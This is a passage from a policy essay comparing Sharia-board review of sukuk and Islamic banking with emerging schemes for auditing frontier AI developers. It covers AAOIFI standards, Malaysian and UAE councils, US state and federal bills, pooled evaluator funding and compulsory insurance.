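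Investors with the added terms receive $5 million a year and then $100 million, whatever happens to the warehouses, unless the manager runs out of money. Usmani objected most strongly to the repurchase promise. In Islamic law an investor earns a profit by bearing the risk of loss, so a manager who guarantees the capital has in effect borrowed it. He objected less to the incentive, which some jurists allow, but pointed out that it did not reward good management. If a business that should earn 15% earned only 10% because of poor management, the manager would still collect everything above 5%.

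The promise had a commercial purpose. *Purchase Undertakings in Recent Sukuk Issuances* (Coats and Motani, 2010) explains that when a company promises to buy the assets back at a fixed price, the rating agency Fitch can treat the sukuk as the company's own debt and ignore what the assets might sell for. Issuers argued that without such terms they would not get the ratings that international investors wanted. Usmani replied that Islamic banks should stop seeking ratings from agencies that don't distinguish between lawful and unlawful products.

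AAOIFI's standards on partnerships and guarantees already prohibited the promise. Scholars on individual boards had approved it anyway, at least in countries where no regulator made them follow the standards. Usmani thought this had been excusable while Islamic banks were few and weak, but he asked the boards to start following the standards.

Maurer cites a commentator who remarked that Usmani must have served on boards that approved some of the sukuk he was condemning. If he did, he may have been a hypocrite, but a more sympathetic explanation is that a scholar who refuses a common contract alone may lose the client to a more lenient colleague. The client has nowhere else to go if all scholars refuse it together. In the earlier formula, a common rule lowers *p*, the extra chance of losing a client by being honest.

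### The 2008 statement and its exception for leases

In February 2008 AAOIFI's scholars issued a statement with six rules. Investors must really own the assets, and the manager must remove them from its own books. A manager may not lend investors money to cover a shortfall. A manager, partner or investment agent may not promise to buy the assets back at face value, but may promise to buy them back at market value or at a price agreed at the time of sale. Besides approving the structure, Sharia boards must check the contracts and how the issuer carries them out.

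The statement made an exception for leases. If a company sells an office block to investors and rents it back, as in the earlier example, it may promise to buy the building back at the original price, as long as it is not also the investors' partner, manager or agent. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Characteristics of True Sale and Repurchase of Assets* contains the same exception. Investors can therefore still receive a fixed rent and get their capital back, which is roughly what Usmani had objected to in partnerships.

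Coats and Motani, lawyers at Clifford Chance, compared deals from 2006 and 2007 with the rule on repurchase. The Jebel Ali Free Zone in Dubai had raised 7.5 billion dirhams (about $2 billion) through a partnership, with a promise to buy out the investors at face value, which appeared to break the rule. Tamweel, a Dubai home-finance company, had raised $210 million by selling a pool of properties outright. Its deal appeared to comply because Tamweel promised to take a property back only if it had misdescribed the property or the occupant objected to the transfer.

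Saudi Electricity Company's deal was harder to judge. Investors bought the right to certain meter-reading charges for 20 years and could sell their certificates back at 90% of face value after five years, 60% after ten or 30% after fifteen. They could also receive an extra 10% every five years, so an investor who sold after the first five would get back all of the original money. But if customers failed to pay their bills, through no fault of the company, the investors would bear the shortfall. The deal had a bond's usual payments and some of an owner's risk, so two honest scholars could apply the same rule to it and disagree.

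The lawyers also point out that a repurchase promise is weaker than a bond guarantee. If the manager in the warehouse example refused to pay $100 million for buildings worth $70 million, an English court might order the purchase. Otherwise, the investors could claim only the $30 million difference and would have to sell the buildings themselves.

### Did the statement cause the fall in sukuk?

New issues of sukuk fell sharply in 2008, though sources differ on the amounts. VoxEU reports a fall from nearly $39 billion to $15.2 billion, or about 61%. MEED's *Islamic bonds market stages slow recovery* (2009) gives a fall from $26.6 billion to $14.9 billion, or 44%. A survey reported in the Law Gazette shows a fall from $42 billion to $20 billion, or 52%.

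The financial crisis was probably the main cause. VoxEU puts the fall in conventional structured finance at about 80%, so sukuk did better than the products they most resembled. In the Gulf, they also gained market share from ordinary bonds, rising from 40% to 45%, according to Arabian Business (2009). If the statement had frightened investors away, sukuk should have lost share there. The slowdown was also most pronounced in Malaysia, where AAOIFI's opinions carried less weight. The rating agency Standard & Poor's blamed the markets too, and its analyst said in Emirates 24/7's *Sukuk outlook is still good* that AAOIFI's comments might have contributed but their effect was difficult to measure.

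The breakdown by contract, which Maurer takes from Moody's, is better evidence that the statement had an effect.

| Contract behind the sukuk | Change in new issues, 2007 to 2008 | Face-value repurchase under the 2008 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Lease (*ijara*) | −8% | Allowed, if the tenant has no other role |
| Sale at a markup (*murabaha*) | Almost −60% | Not the main issue; other rules restrict trading in debts |
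| Investors' money, manager's work (*mudaraba*) | −68% | Prohibited |
| Partnership (*musharaka*) | −83% | Prohibited |

Issuers could switch from partnerships to leases, so the gap between 8% and 83% doesn't measure how much business the statement destroyed. If companies had issued $10 billion each of leases and partnerships, and the crisis halved both, $5 billion of each would remain. If issuers then switched $4 billion from partnerships to leases, leases would be down 10% and partnerships 90%, but the total would be the same as if nobody had switched.

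Something like this seems to have happened in 2008, when leases replaced mudaraba as the most common structure. It is less clear how far issuers obeyed the other rules. TradeArabia's *Sukuk market witnessing slump* (2008) reported that only one new issue had complied with the ruling, so some of the leases may have taken the permitted form without really transferring ownership.

Until October 2008, holders of sukuk had to deduct losses in asset value from income, while holders of conventional bonds could record them as a temporary reduction in equity. After complaints from the market, AAOIFI changed its accounting standard that month to give sukuk similar treatment. It normally publishes a draft and holds a public hearing first, but it skipped both, describing the change as urgent. Maurer sees a conflict between AAOIFI's principles and its wish to respond to the market. The change is only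 modest evidence of capture, because it concerned accounting rather than Sharia and regulators elsewhere were also relaxing accounting rules that autumn.

### The dispute over Standard 62

In its 2008 statement, AAOIFI told issuers to transfer ownership, but most sukuk still leave investors relying on the issuer's promise to pay. According to Baker McKenzie's *United Arab Emirates*, AAOIFI's November 2023 draft of Sharia Standard 62 would require an actual transfer of ownership even in lease sukuk. This would restrict the option that issuers chose in 2008.

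The change would matter most when a company fails. Suppose it can pay its ordinary creditors 40 cents on the dollar. Holders of $100 million of its sukuk, who today usually rank with those creditors, would get $40 million. If they truly owned the office block, other creditors could not claim it, and they would keep a building that might be worth $80 million or only $20 million. In Naoufal's *Sukuk at a turning point* (2026), a Moody's analyst argues that ownership could improve recoveries. Fitch's head of Islamic finance, Bashar Al Natoor, replies that courts in the main sukuk countries have hardly tested such rights.

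Issuers and investors have other objections. Many funds buy sukuk because they behave like bonds, and might have to sell them if returns depended on a building. A government may be unable to hand over legal ownership of an airport. AAOIFI's accounting standards were written for current sukuk, so two banks might report the same new certificate differently. Bloomberg Tax's *Fitch Warns on Rule That Could Turn Sukuk Similar to Equity* (2025) reports that Al Natoor warned in March 2025 that the draft could make sukuk resemble shares, which credit agencies could not rate. He added that countries might find less disruptive ways to apply it.

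AAOIFI held public hearings in February 2025 and indicated that it would probably approve the standard that year and give issuers one to three years to adapt, as Economy Middle East's *AAOIFI Sharia Standard 62 to shape the future of the sukuk market* reported. In April, AAOIFI said in its *Press Release from the Accounting and Auditing Organisation for Islamic Financial Institutions* (2025) that its scholars were amending the text in response to industry comments. In November its secretary general, Omar Mustafa Ansari, said, "We have put it on hold," according to EnterpriseAM. He promised at least one more round of consultation with central banks, large issuers, rating agencies and lawyers. IFN Investor's *AAOIFI pauses Standard 62* adds that he expected existing sukuk to be exempt and that the aim of reinforcing Sharia principles had not changed.

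AAOIFI still described the standard as a draft in June 2026, and there appears to be no final version as of early December. Meanwhile, the outstanding major-currency sukuk that Fitch rates grew 13% in the year to the end of June, to more than $221 billion, according to Arab News' *Fitch-rated hard-currency sukuk climbs 13% to exceed $221bn in H1* (2026). Either investors doubt that the strict version will pass, or they expect to cope with it.

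### Less shopping, more lobbying

A common standard leaves a bank less to gain by asking several scholars. In the earlier example, five scholars each approve 20% of bad products, so a bank that asks all five has a 67% chance of getting at least one approval for a bad product. If a standard settles 90% of cases and is wrong as often as a single scholar, that chance falls to about 25%.

Suppose lobbying has weakened the standard so that it lets through 40% of the bad products it covers. A bank that shops for approval by asking five scholars then gets a bad product approved 43% of the time, which is still lower than with no standard. But review gets worse at a bank that asks one scholar and accepts the answer, because the chance that a bad product is approved rises from 20% to 38%.

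Firms have more reason to lobby AAOIFI than to lobby any one scholar, because a single change to a standard can affect a market of about $1 trillion. The delay to Standard 62 came after investors objected, which fits the claim that standards shift the pressure to whoever writes them. But lobbying a standard-setter is easier to detect than a bank manager's private call to a member of the bank's Sharia board, because anyone can compare the 2023 draft with the final text. Some of the objections to the draft are also reasonable, and a scholar with no clients might share them. Capture will be a more plausible explanation if AAOIFI drops the requirement to transfer ownership than it is now, while the draft is on hold.

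In 2008, AAOIFI's scholars condemned products that their own clients were selling, which suggests that AAOIFI does not merely serve the industry. But enforcement was weak. Scholars approved the Dana Gas certificates five years after the 2008 statement had prohibited the kind of repurchase promise they contained. Compliance seems to have improved once a regulator stepped in. Fitch Ratings' *Sukuk documentation adapts to AAOIFI standards, impact untested* found that after the UAE's central bank adopted the standards, most of the sukuk Fitch rated from 2021 to September 2022 contained new clauses. Some let investors sell their certificates back if too few of the underlying assets are tangible. Fitch added that issuers had adapted to varying degrees.

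National adoption also lets issuers shop among countries. An issuer that dislikes the UAE's rules can sell under another country's, and a regulator that wants the business has a reason to be accommodating. A standard can prevent this only if the main markets adopt the same text.

### Who may review an AI developer

AI has no equivalent of AAOIFI. Evaluators, developers, governments and international standards bodies have each written their own documents, most of which cover only one of the three matters.

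The AI Evaluator Forum's operating conditions, known as AEF-1, mainly concern who may review. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as covering access to the model, pay that depends on the result, and recusal of people with a conflict of interest. An evaluator who would earn a $50,000 bonus for a favourable report could not meet the condition on pay. An ordinary fee does not depend on the result, so the condition allows it, even though the evaluator still has an incentive to please a client who might hire it again. The condition on access partly concerns how to review, since an evaluator who sees too little of the model can be independent and still wrong.

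ISO/IEC 42006, which two international standards bodies published in July 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems. A management system is a company's procedures for handling AI risks, such as rules on who must approve a new model and how staff record incidents. The requirements build on older rules that forbid certifiers from selling advice on the management systems they certify, so a consulting company that helped a developer design its procedures could not also certify them.

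A developer can earn a certificate of this kind by showing an auditor that it has a procedure for assessing biological risk and follows it, even if the auditor never tests whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The developer also chooses and pays its certifier.

Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* calls for the other features of an established profession: an agreed list of skills, public registers of members, and a disciplinary process that can remove them. Brundage and colleagues make similar proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing*, including accreditation, cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms to prevent evaluator shopping. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. Without something like it, a firm that broke AEF-1 could keep working as an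 auditor, though its reputation might suffer.

### How to carry out an AI review

The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose mostly define how deep a review goes. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the second level, an auditor would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the whole company rather than one model. They consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible. Labeling audits by level could make it harder for developers to shop by narrowing an audit's scope, because customers could see that one developer had bought a first-level audit and its rival a second-level one.

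They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. If an auditor found in March that a model's safeguards worked, and the developer replaced the model in April, the developer could not keep citing the March finding.

Governments have begun to write guidance on method. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, has produced best-practice guidance for outside evaluators. The UK AISI expects it to make evaluations easier to compare.

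NIST, the US standards agency, has taken a looser approach. In its *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation*, it offers to draft a general framework and then hand the text to international standards bodies. It does not plan to prescribe particular tests, because methods are changing too quickly.

AI developers have tried to influence NIST's testing standard, as sukuk issuers did with AAOIFI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asks for separate guidance on the most advanced models and points NIST to practices described in the forum's own reports. The advice may be good, since developers know more than almost anyone about testing these models, but the forum's members would also find it much easier to meet a standard based on what they already do.

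| Document | Matter it mainly settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Who may review | How to discipline an evaluator that breaks it |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Who may certify a management system | Whether a given model is safe |
| Assurance levels from Brundage and colleagues | How deep a review goes | How to reach the two highest levels |
| Guidance from the government network | How to evaluate a model | Which results should stop a release |
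| Outline from NIST | How to plan tests | Which tests to use |

### No agreed line between safe and unsafe

The definition of compliance is the least settled of the three matters in AI. The leading developers have written safety policies, but each company sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities. The White House accord also leaves developers to write their own internal standards.

Suppose two developers run the same trial, and each model raises the share of novices who complete a key laboratory task from 10% to 15%. One developer's policy treats any clear improvement as dangerous, while the other's treats an improvement as dangerous only if the share doubles. Two honest and competent auditors would fail the first developer and pass the second, although the models are equally risky. Raising the assurance level wouldn't help, because a deeper audit would only show with more certainty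 that the second developer's model had stayed below its lax threshold.

Brundage and colleagues would reduce this problem by having auditors judge companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies, and by letting auditors choose their own criteria. But if each auditor chooses different criteria, a developer can shop for the auditor whose criteria suit it.

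Islamic finance has the opposite pattern. AAOIFI has published dozens of standards on which contracts are lawful, while its rules on who may review have left scholars free to sit on many boards. Its scholars could draw on religious texts and centuries of legal argument. AI evaluators have much less to work from, because nobody knows how many more attacks would follow if 5% more novices could complete a laboratory task. If they agreed on a threshold too early, every developer could pass the same mistaken test. Until there is better evidence, auditors could publish the measured result with the verdict, so a reader who thinks 15% is too high does not have to accept the company's threshold.

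## Taking the choice of reviewer away from the client

A common standard restricts what a reviewer can approve, but the firm usually still picks the reviewer who applies it. A regulator can reduce the firm's influence over the reviewer by taking away one or more of its powers over the review.

| Power | How a regulator could take it from a bank | How a government could take it from an AI developer |
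|---|---|---|
| The final word | Let a national council overrule the bank's scholars | Require official approval before a release |
| The choice of reviewer | Vet the scholars whom the bank nominates | Have a public body assign the evaluator |
| The payment | Pay scholars from a levy on all banks | Pay evaluators from a levy on all developers |
| The power to dismiss | Require the regulator's consent | Give evaluators fixed terms |

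A firm that loses one power over its reviewers can still use the others. Meta, which owns Facebook, funds the Oversight Board, an outside panel that hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta first put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to run the board for six years, and nobody can end a member's contract without the consent of a separate group of trustees. Meta therefore can't dismiss a member for an unwelcome ruling. But the board depends on Meta to keep adding money to the trust, so the company could still let the whole board close.

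### Malaysia's central council

Malaysia's central bank set up a national Shariah Advisory Council in 1997, but for the first decade judges could disagree with it. In 2008 a High Court judge, Abdul Wahab Patail, ruled on a contract that many Malaysians used to buy homes. Under it, the customer sold the house to the bank for cash and immediately bought it back at a higher price, payable over many years. He decided that this was not a genuine sale and that the banks could recover only the money they had advanced. An appeal court rejected his reasoning the next year.

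The Central Bank of Malaysia Act 2009 then gave the council the final word. If a bank's own scholars disagree with the council, the council's ruling prevails. Courts must either consider the council's published rulings or refer the question to it, and its answer to a referred question binds the court. The King appoints the members on the advice of the finance minister, who must first consult the central bank. Malaysia has also barred council members from sitting on the Sharia committees of individual banks, so they have no clients to protect when they write a rule, whereas AAOIFI's scholars often do.

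Each bank still has its own committee, which applies the council's rulings to particular products and checks that staff follow them. Suppose the council has ruled that a bank must own copper before selling it to a customer. A committee that waived this condition would not help the bank, because its approval would have no effect. But the bank's committee still judges whether the bank owned the copper on a given day. The council therefore removes most of the gain from shopping for a lenient legal opinion, but much less of the gain from shopping for a careless inspector.

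The council's power over the courts has been controversial. A company that had leased ships from Kuwait Finance House's Malaysian bank argued that the lease broke Sharia by making the company responsible for major maintenance. The judge had to accept the council's view on this, and the company objected that only courts may exercise judicial power. In 2019 Malaysia's highest court upheld the council's power by five votes to four.

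Malaysian banks' retreat from bay' al-'inah, a sale and immediate buy-back between the same two parties, shows how quickly a central council can change a whole industry's practice, which individual committees had not managed to do. Around 2012 the authorities tightened the conditions on the contract, in particular by insisting that neither sale depend on the other, and banks then largely switched to tawarruq. It is less clear that review became more accurate, because the International Islamic Fiqh Academy rejects organised tawarruq too.

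Malaysia's central bank has a stake in the council's rulings, because it promotes the country as a centre for Islamic finance. A council that works under the central bank may hesitate to condemn a contract that billions of dollars of financing depend on. If a central council is too lenient, nobody else in the country can correct it. When each bank makes the final decision, a strict scholar can at least refuse a doubtful product at one bank, and before 2009 a sceptical judge could refuse to enforce the contract.

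### The Higher Shari'ah Authority in the UAE

The United Arab Emirates formed a similar body, the Higher Shari'ah Authority, in 2018. A banking law from that year made its fatwas binding on Islamic banks and their Sharia committees. The Authority approves nominees to a bank's Sharia committee before the shareholders vote on them, and it settles disagreements between the committee and the directors. A UAE bank therefore loses the final say on Sharia compliance and some control over who reviews it, but it still nominates and pays the scholars.

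The Authority made AAOIFI's standards compulsory from September 2018. The best before-and-after evidence comes from Fitch, which found new clauses in most of the UAE sukuk it rated afterwards. The clauses show that issuers' lawyers responded to the rule, but not whether anyone checks that issuers comply with them.

The change also had a drawback. Standard & Poor's linked a slowdown in UAE sukuk in 2021 partly to the difficulty of meeting the newly compulsory standards. Some of that delay was probably justified by the stricter review, since a rule that never delays anyone probably changes little. But a central authority can also be slow because it has too few scholars. If 20 banks each send it one new product a month and its scholars can review only ten in that time, 120 products will be waiting after a year, and the banks will press it to look less closely.

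Firms can also try to avoid the authority altogether. They may not need to leave the country to do so, because the banking law does not apply in the UAE's financial free zones, such as the Dubai International Financial Centre. How easily firms can move depends on what they sell. A bank whose customers visit its branches in Abu Dhabi can hardly serve them from elsewhere, but a sukuk issuer can choose among countries.

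### Bahrain's external audit

Bahrain kept each bank's Sharia board and added another reviewer. Rules issued by the central bank in 2017 require an outside firm to audit each Islamic bank's compliance with Sharia, in addition to the bank's internal Sharia audit.

An outside auditor can learn a lot from a small sample. Suppose a bank arranges 10,000 tawarruq contracts in a year, and in 5% of them it never bought any copper. If the auditor picks 60 contracts at random and asks the brokers and the warehouse for records, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one false contract. If only 1% are false, the chance falls to 45%. The auditor has to pick the contracts, because a bank that chose the 60 itself could easily leave out the false ones.

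The bank still hires and pays the outside firm, so the pressures of client-pays review apply to it too. But Bahrain has stopped the bank from relying on a single friendly reviewer, since scholars who overlook a breach now risk someone else finding it. In the earlier formula, the audit raises *q*, the chance of exposure, but it doesn't help if the scholars' ruling is too lenient.

Apparently no one has published a count of the breaches that Bahraini banks' reviewers found before and after the audits began. Even with such a count, a rise could mean either that banks were behaving worse or that auditors were looking harder. The Gujarat experiment could separate the two only because its researchers took their own measurements.

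### How many boards a scholar may join

Some countries limit how many boards one scholar may join. Malaysia lets a scholar serve one Islamic bank and one Islamic insurer, and Oman does not let a scholar serve two competing banks. These limits reduce shared membership between boards within a country, and Malaysia's experience suggests they can also bring more scholars into the work.

But a seat limit can make a scholar more dependent on the bank. If every board pays the same, a scholar with ten seats loses a tenth of his board income when one bank drops him, while a scholar with one seat loses all of it. The scholar with one seat, like the rabbi who certified a single factory, also has no other clients to lose if someone exposes a false approval.

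Malaysia reduces the problem by requiring banks to get the central bank's consent before dismissing a scholar. Many scholars there also teach at universities, and a professor can afford to lose $30,000 more easily than someone who lives on board fees. A country that copied the limit without the other protections could end up with more scholars who are each easier to pressure.

### Illinois, California and Connecticut

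American lawmakers have focused on who may review AI. Most of the new laws refer to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to check AI systems or their developers. In most versions, the developer still chooses which one to hire.

Illinois has gone furthest in making review compulsory. SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, focused on catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues report that the law requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies but names no body to approve them. The developer therefore seems to choose its own auditor.

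A lot will depend on how Illinois interprets financial independence. If an auditor may not own shares in a developer, most audit firms could comply. If an auditor may not rely on a developer for much of its income, a specialist with three clients would struggle to qualify, while a large accounting firm would qualify easily. Taken literally, the requirement could even rule out any auditor paid by the developer, in which case somebody else would have to pay for the audits.

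On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed a much weaker version of SB 813, a bill that AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reported had failed. The version that article described would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. The drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators removed this protection in stages. An early draft would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if one of these organisations had certified its product, unless the injured person could prove otherwise.

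The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for IVOs. An IVO must manage its conflicts of interest, and its operations and management must be independent of the firm it assesses. That firm may pay it reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. The agency must also create procedures for suspending IVOs, and consider conflicts of interest when it does so. Nobody has to hire an IVO to develop, sell or use AI in California.

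Developers may still want an audit because it can help them in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, having been audited under a recognised standard counts as evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. Suppose a developer faces a $1 billion claim, and an audit cuts its chance of losing from 30% to 25%. The audit is then worth $50 million to the developer, which gives it a strong reason to prefer a lenient IVO.

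A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. According to the bill's digest, published by CalMatters, auditors may not seek or accept a job with a firm while they are auditing it, or take on an audit if they have a financial, business or other relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register. If the assessment had been an audit covered by the law, a METR employee who was discussing a job at Anthropic would have had to stop those talks or leave the assessment. As the digest describes it, the ban on job talks lasts only as long as the audit, so an auditor could still hope for an offer afterwards.

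In May 2026, Connecticut passed a law setting up a smaller experiment. Its Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs to check AI systems against standards the state sets. Taking part is voluntary, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. A company that passes can cite the result in its defence in a civil case. Fathom is a non-profit that developed model legislation for IVOs and backed SB 813, so it has an interest in the idea's success.

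With only five IVOs, Connecticut could compare them. If one passed 95% of the systems it reviewed and another passed 60% of similar ones, officials would have reason to ask why. The answer would be hard to learn from a voluntary scheme, because companies with weak systems might all apply to the same IVO or not apply at all. The department could get a better answer by sending each of a few systems to two IVOs without telling either about the other.

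### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026, after working on an earlier draft with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill would create two compulsory reviews.

The annual compliance audit would apply to developers that earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. An outside auditor would check whether the developer followed its published safety framework. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the payment could not depend on the result. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

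The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the framework itself was good enough, including for models used only internally. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the department and the developer at the same time. This would prevent a developer from reading a draft, dismissing the IVO and keeping the finding from the government, as it could under a private contract.

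To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and disclose where its money came from. The department would write the detailed rules, and would have to revoke the licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophe. The IVO would keep its licence if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. The threat of revocation raises *L* in the earlier formula, because an IVO could lose its whole business over one false pass.

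The threat is weaker than it looks, because someone first has to establish that the pass was false. Under the bill, protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose one IVO puts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster at 1% and another at 5%. The expected yearly harm is then $1 billion or $5 billion, so a model with $3 billion of yearly benefits passes the first review and fails the second. Neither IVO has been dishonest, and we could not tell from several years without a disaster which was right. A developer free to choose between them would have good reason to prefer the first.

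The Foundation for American Innovation supports the bill's approach because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law and draws on private specialists' expertise. AI Frontiers objects that such frameworks let developers select and pay the bodies that certify them, so an IVO's commercial interests could conflict with strict standards. Both are right about the bill, which reduces a developer's control over the evidence and the report but still lets the developer choose its reviewer.

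Trahan has since revised the bill, which may have changed some of the July terms on auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the revised version as the least prescriptive of three serious proposals in Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits could continue alongside a federal system.

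The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would go furthest in taking the final decision away from developers. Developers would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model, so a favourable report from a friendly evaluator would no longer be enough. The regulator would face the same questions as Malaysia's council. It might approve a model because the government wanted American companies to stay ahead, or refuse one because its maker had fallen out with the president.

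| Law or bill | Who selects the reviewer | Who pays | What independence requires | What is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently the developer | Probably the developer | Financial independence from frontier developers | A yearly audit of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The firm | The firm may pay, at market rates | No pay tied to results; no conflicting interests or job talks during an audit | Registration for auditors, but no duty to hire one |
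| Connecticut's pilot | The firm, from up to five approved IVOs | Typically the firm | State approval of each IVO | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), compliance audit | The developer | The developer | No financial interest in each other; no pay tied to results | A yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), IVO review | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer | Independence from the AI industry, as the department defines it | A report at least every six months |

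AI companies disagree about how much choice to give up. Fathom reports that OpenAI's proposals would let developers hire their own auditors, whereas Anthropic called in June 2026 for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. But Anthropic itself chose Accenture that September, when no such pool existed yet.

### A pooled fund that assigns the evaluators

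In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed a fund that would take both the payment and the choice of reviewer away from developers. It would work as follows:

1. A law requires developers to pay a fee in advance. The fee depends on how much work their models will need, including how many families of models they have and how often those change.
2. A fund administrator collects the money. Neither developers nor IVOs have any part in governing it, and a public body approves its budget and fees.
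3. The administrator divides the money among five accounts: ordinary reviews; a reserve for repeat tests and incidents; shared methods and new evaluators; public reporting; and administration.
4. When a model needs a review, qualified IVOs bid for the work. Each submits a plan that states the question, the version of the model, the methods and the evidence it needs.
5. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rejects bids that lack the necessary skill or security. It compares costs only among the rest, and can rotate the work between them.
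6. The developer may object if it can document a conflict of interest or a missing qualification. It cannot pick a replacement.
7. The administrator pays as the IVO reaches milestones, such as completing its data collection and submitting its final report. It never needs to see the findings, and an IVO earns no more for a favourable result or for finding more failures.
8. The IVO gives its findings to the developer and to the body that licenses IVOs.

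Suppose a developer pays $10 million into the fund, and its new model needs to be tested for biological risk. Four IVOs bid. The committee rejects one that has no biologists and another whose computers are insecure, then chooses between the other two, whose plans cost $3 million and $4 million. If the winner writes a damning report, the developer cannot withhold the final payment or award the next contract to the other bidder.

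The proposal also deals with developers' control over access, which gives them leverage even over evaluators that take no fee. If a developer refuses to hand over evidence, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision on whether it must. An IVO that still doesn't get what it needs can report that the evidence was insufficient. Without that option, a developer might do better by hiding a bad test result than by showing it.

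The best argument for the fund is that it would break the link between a harsh report and lost business, much as the reforms in Gujarat did. Its reserve would also make exposure more likely, since neither the developer nor the original IVO could veto a repeat test.

Other industries provide partial precedents. Kalkar and colleagues cite the board that has supervised American company auditors since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Public companies fund the board through compulsory fees, but each company still selects and pays its own auditor. Drug regulation is a closer match. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products, and they cannot choose a different agency.

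Drug reviews still faced some pressure, because the agency accepted target dates for its decisions in return for the fees. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the agency disputed their data. AI developers release models much more often than drug companies release drugs, so a fund that depended on AI developers' fees could expect similar demands for speed.

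The fund's main weakness is that it gives the administrator and its committee much of the power that developers now have. An IVO that wanted more work would try to satisfy the committee. If most members thought that fears about AI were exaggerated, or that catastrophe was close, they might unknowingly favour evaluators who agreed with them. In Gujarat the researchers assigned auditors at random, so nobody could influence the choice. A fund could do the same among qualified bidders, but a specialised field may have only one or two.

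It would also take years to build. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the licensing body, the fund administrator and the bodies that would certify evaluators mostly do not exist yet. Tech Policy Press' earlier *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* could start sooner, because the Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the first money. But the forum's members are the developers under review, and if contributions were voluntary, a developer that disliked the fund's evaluators could stop paying.

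### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. The developer still chooses and pays the insurer, but the insurer has to pay if a model causes harm, so it has its own reason to find out how dangerous the model is. The fire insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories also stood to lose money if they were too lenient.

Suppose an insurer covers up to $10 billion of damage from a developer's models. If the insurer ignores a serious flaw that raises the yearly chance of a full payout from 1% to 1.5%, its expected loss rises by $50 million a year. An evaluator with a $5 million contract has no comparable stake. The insurer can also charge more, insist on better safeguards or refuse cover, and without cover the developer could not legally operate.

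An insurer may also have reasons to improve safety that its clients lack. A LawAI post gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the neighbouring houses. The owner gets only part of the benefit, so may decide that fireproofing isn't worth the cost, but a company that insures most of the street gets much more of it. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers could pay for research on a flaw they all shared.

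Trout (2024) proposed that the government run the insurance. Developers above a certain level of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, priced according to risk, and Trout recommended basing it on effective computing power. Developers could not easily shop around for a lower fee, because setting it takes little judgement. But two training runs of the same size would incur the same fee even if one developer had taken far more care, so the fee would reward good safeguards less than a price that reflected them.

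The main weakness of relying on insurers is that they cannot yet judge the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers cannot see which models their customers use, how customers control those models, or whether the safeguards customers claim exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify customers' security. An AI insurer would therefore need its own evaluators, and would draw them from the same small group of specialists as everyone else.

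Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a report that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. If insurance were compulsory and nobody would sell it, the government would have to provide it, weaken the requirement or stop AI development.

An insurer also cares only about the harm it would have to pay for. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that American developers are generally liable only if an injured person can prove that a well-established precaution would have prevented the harm. A new kind of AI failure may have no established precaution, so compulsory insurance would achieve little unless lawmakers widened developers' liability. An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent damage above the policy's limit. If a disaster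 caused $200 billion of damage, the insurer in the example would still pay only $10 billion.

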